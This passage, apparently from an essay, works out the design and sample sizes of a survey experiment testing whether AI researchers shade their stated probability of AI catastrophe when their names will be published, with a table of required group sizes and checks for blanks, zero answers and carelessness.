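The top two groups answered under the same conditions, so the fall from 10 to 8 percent comes from who was willing to risk being named. The two lottery groups contain the same kinds of people, so the fall from 8 to 6 percent comes from what people say when their names will appear. As a check, the two named groups should give similar answers. If they don't, people who accept a lottery must differ from people who accept certain publication, perhaps because some of them are hoping to draw a code.

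The organisers would have to publish the names they had promised to publish. Deceiving participants would work once, but researchers would then distrust the next survey. The organisers should also record who has already stated a probability in public, because those people may repeat it whatever the conditions. Publishing a name exposes the answer to both colleagues and the public, so separating the two pressures would require another group whose names are shown only to the other participants.

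### How many researchers?

Under the standard formula, each group needs about 16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)² people, where *s* is the standard deviation of their answers and *d* is the smallest true difference between the groups that the organiser wants to detect, both in log-odds. The 16 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference.

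If *s* is 2 and attribution halves or doubles the odds, a difference of 0.69 in log-odds, each group needs about 135 people. An effect of that size is reasonable to assume, since it is roughly the gap between Marta's honest 19 percent and the 10 percent she would state if she feared standing out.

The assumed standard deviation is probably too low. Hanania reports quartiles of 1 and 25 percent for AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, which are 3.5 apart in log-odds. The quartiles of a bell curve are about 1.35 standard deviations apart, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2.6. The table shows the number of people per group under both values.

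| Change in the odds | An average of 5% becomes | People per group, *s* = 2 | People per group, *s* = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 9.5% | 135 | 225 |
| Up by half | 7.3% | 390 | 660 |
| Up by a quarter | 6.2% | 1,290 | 2,170 |

Bensinger's survey had 44 respondents, the other 2021 survey of people working on AI risk had 75, and the published answers from the 2026 summit came from 59. None of these samples was large enough to detect a doubling, even if split into only two groups.

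AI Impacts' surveys could compare the four groups. Dividing the 1,580 respondents from December 2024 equally would have put 395 in each group, enough to detect a change of about 70 percent in the odds, assuming the larger standard deviation. A new survey with four groups of 225 would need about 6,000 invitations at a 15 percent response rate, a third as many as AI Impacts sent in 2023. It would need more if the prospect of being named discouraged people from responding.

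Measuring refusal and shading separately takes more people than measuring their combined effect. If together they halve the odds and each contributes equally, each changes the odds by a factor of only 1.4, and the organiser needs four times as many people, or about 900 per group. She could reduce that number by recruiting people whose earlier answers she already has. If their old and new answers had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the old ones would roughly halve the number needed. But people who remember their old answers may repeat them, which would hide part of the effect.

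If some people shade their answers up and others shade them down, the changes can cancel out in the average, so the organiser should decide in advance to compare the spread of the answers too. With 135 people per group and roughly bell-shaped answers, she could detect a change of about 25% in the standard deviation. She should also count how many people in each group leave the catastrophe question blank, since some researchers may respond to being named by skipping it.

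The analysis also needs a rule, set in advance, for answers of 0 percent, because zero has no log-odds. Replacing them with 0.1 percent is reasonable, but replacing them with 0.01 percent would put each one a further 2.3 units down the log-odds scale, and a handful of such answers could change the result.

Finally, people might give different answers under a code because they take less care, rather than because they are more candid. The organiser could check for carelessness by asking for the probability of catastrophe by 2050 and, several pages later, by 2100. The 2100 probability can't be lower, since it covers the years to 2050 as well. If people answering under a code gave a lower probability for 2100 more often than named people did, she would have reason to doubt that the coded answers were more reliable.
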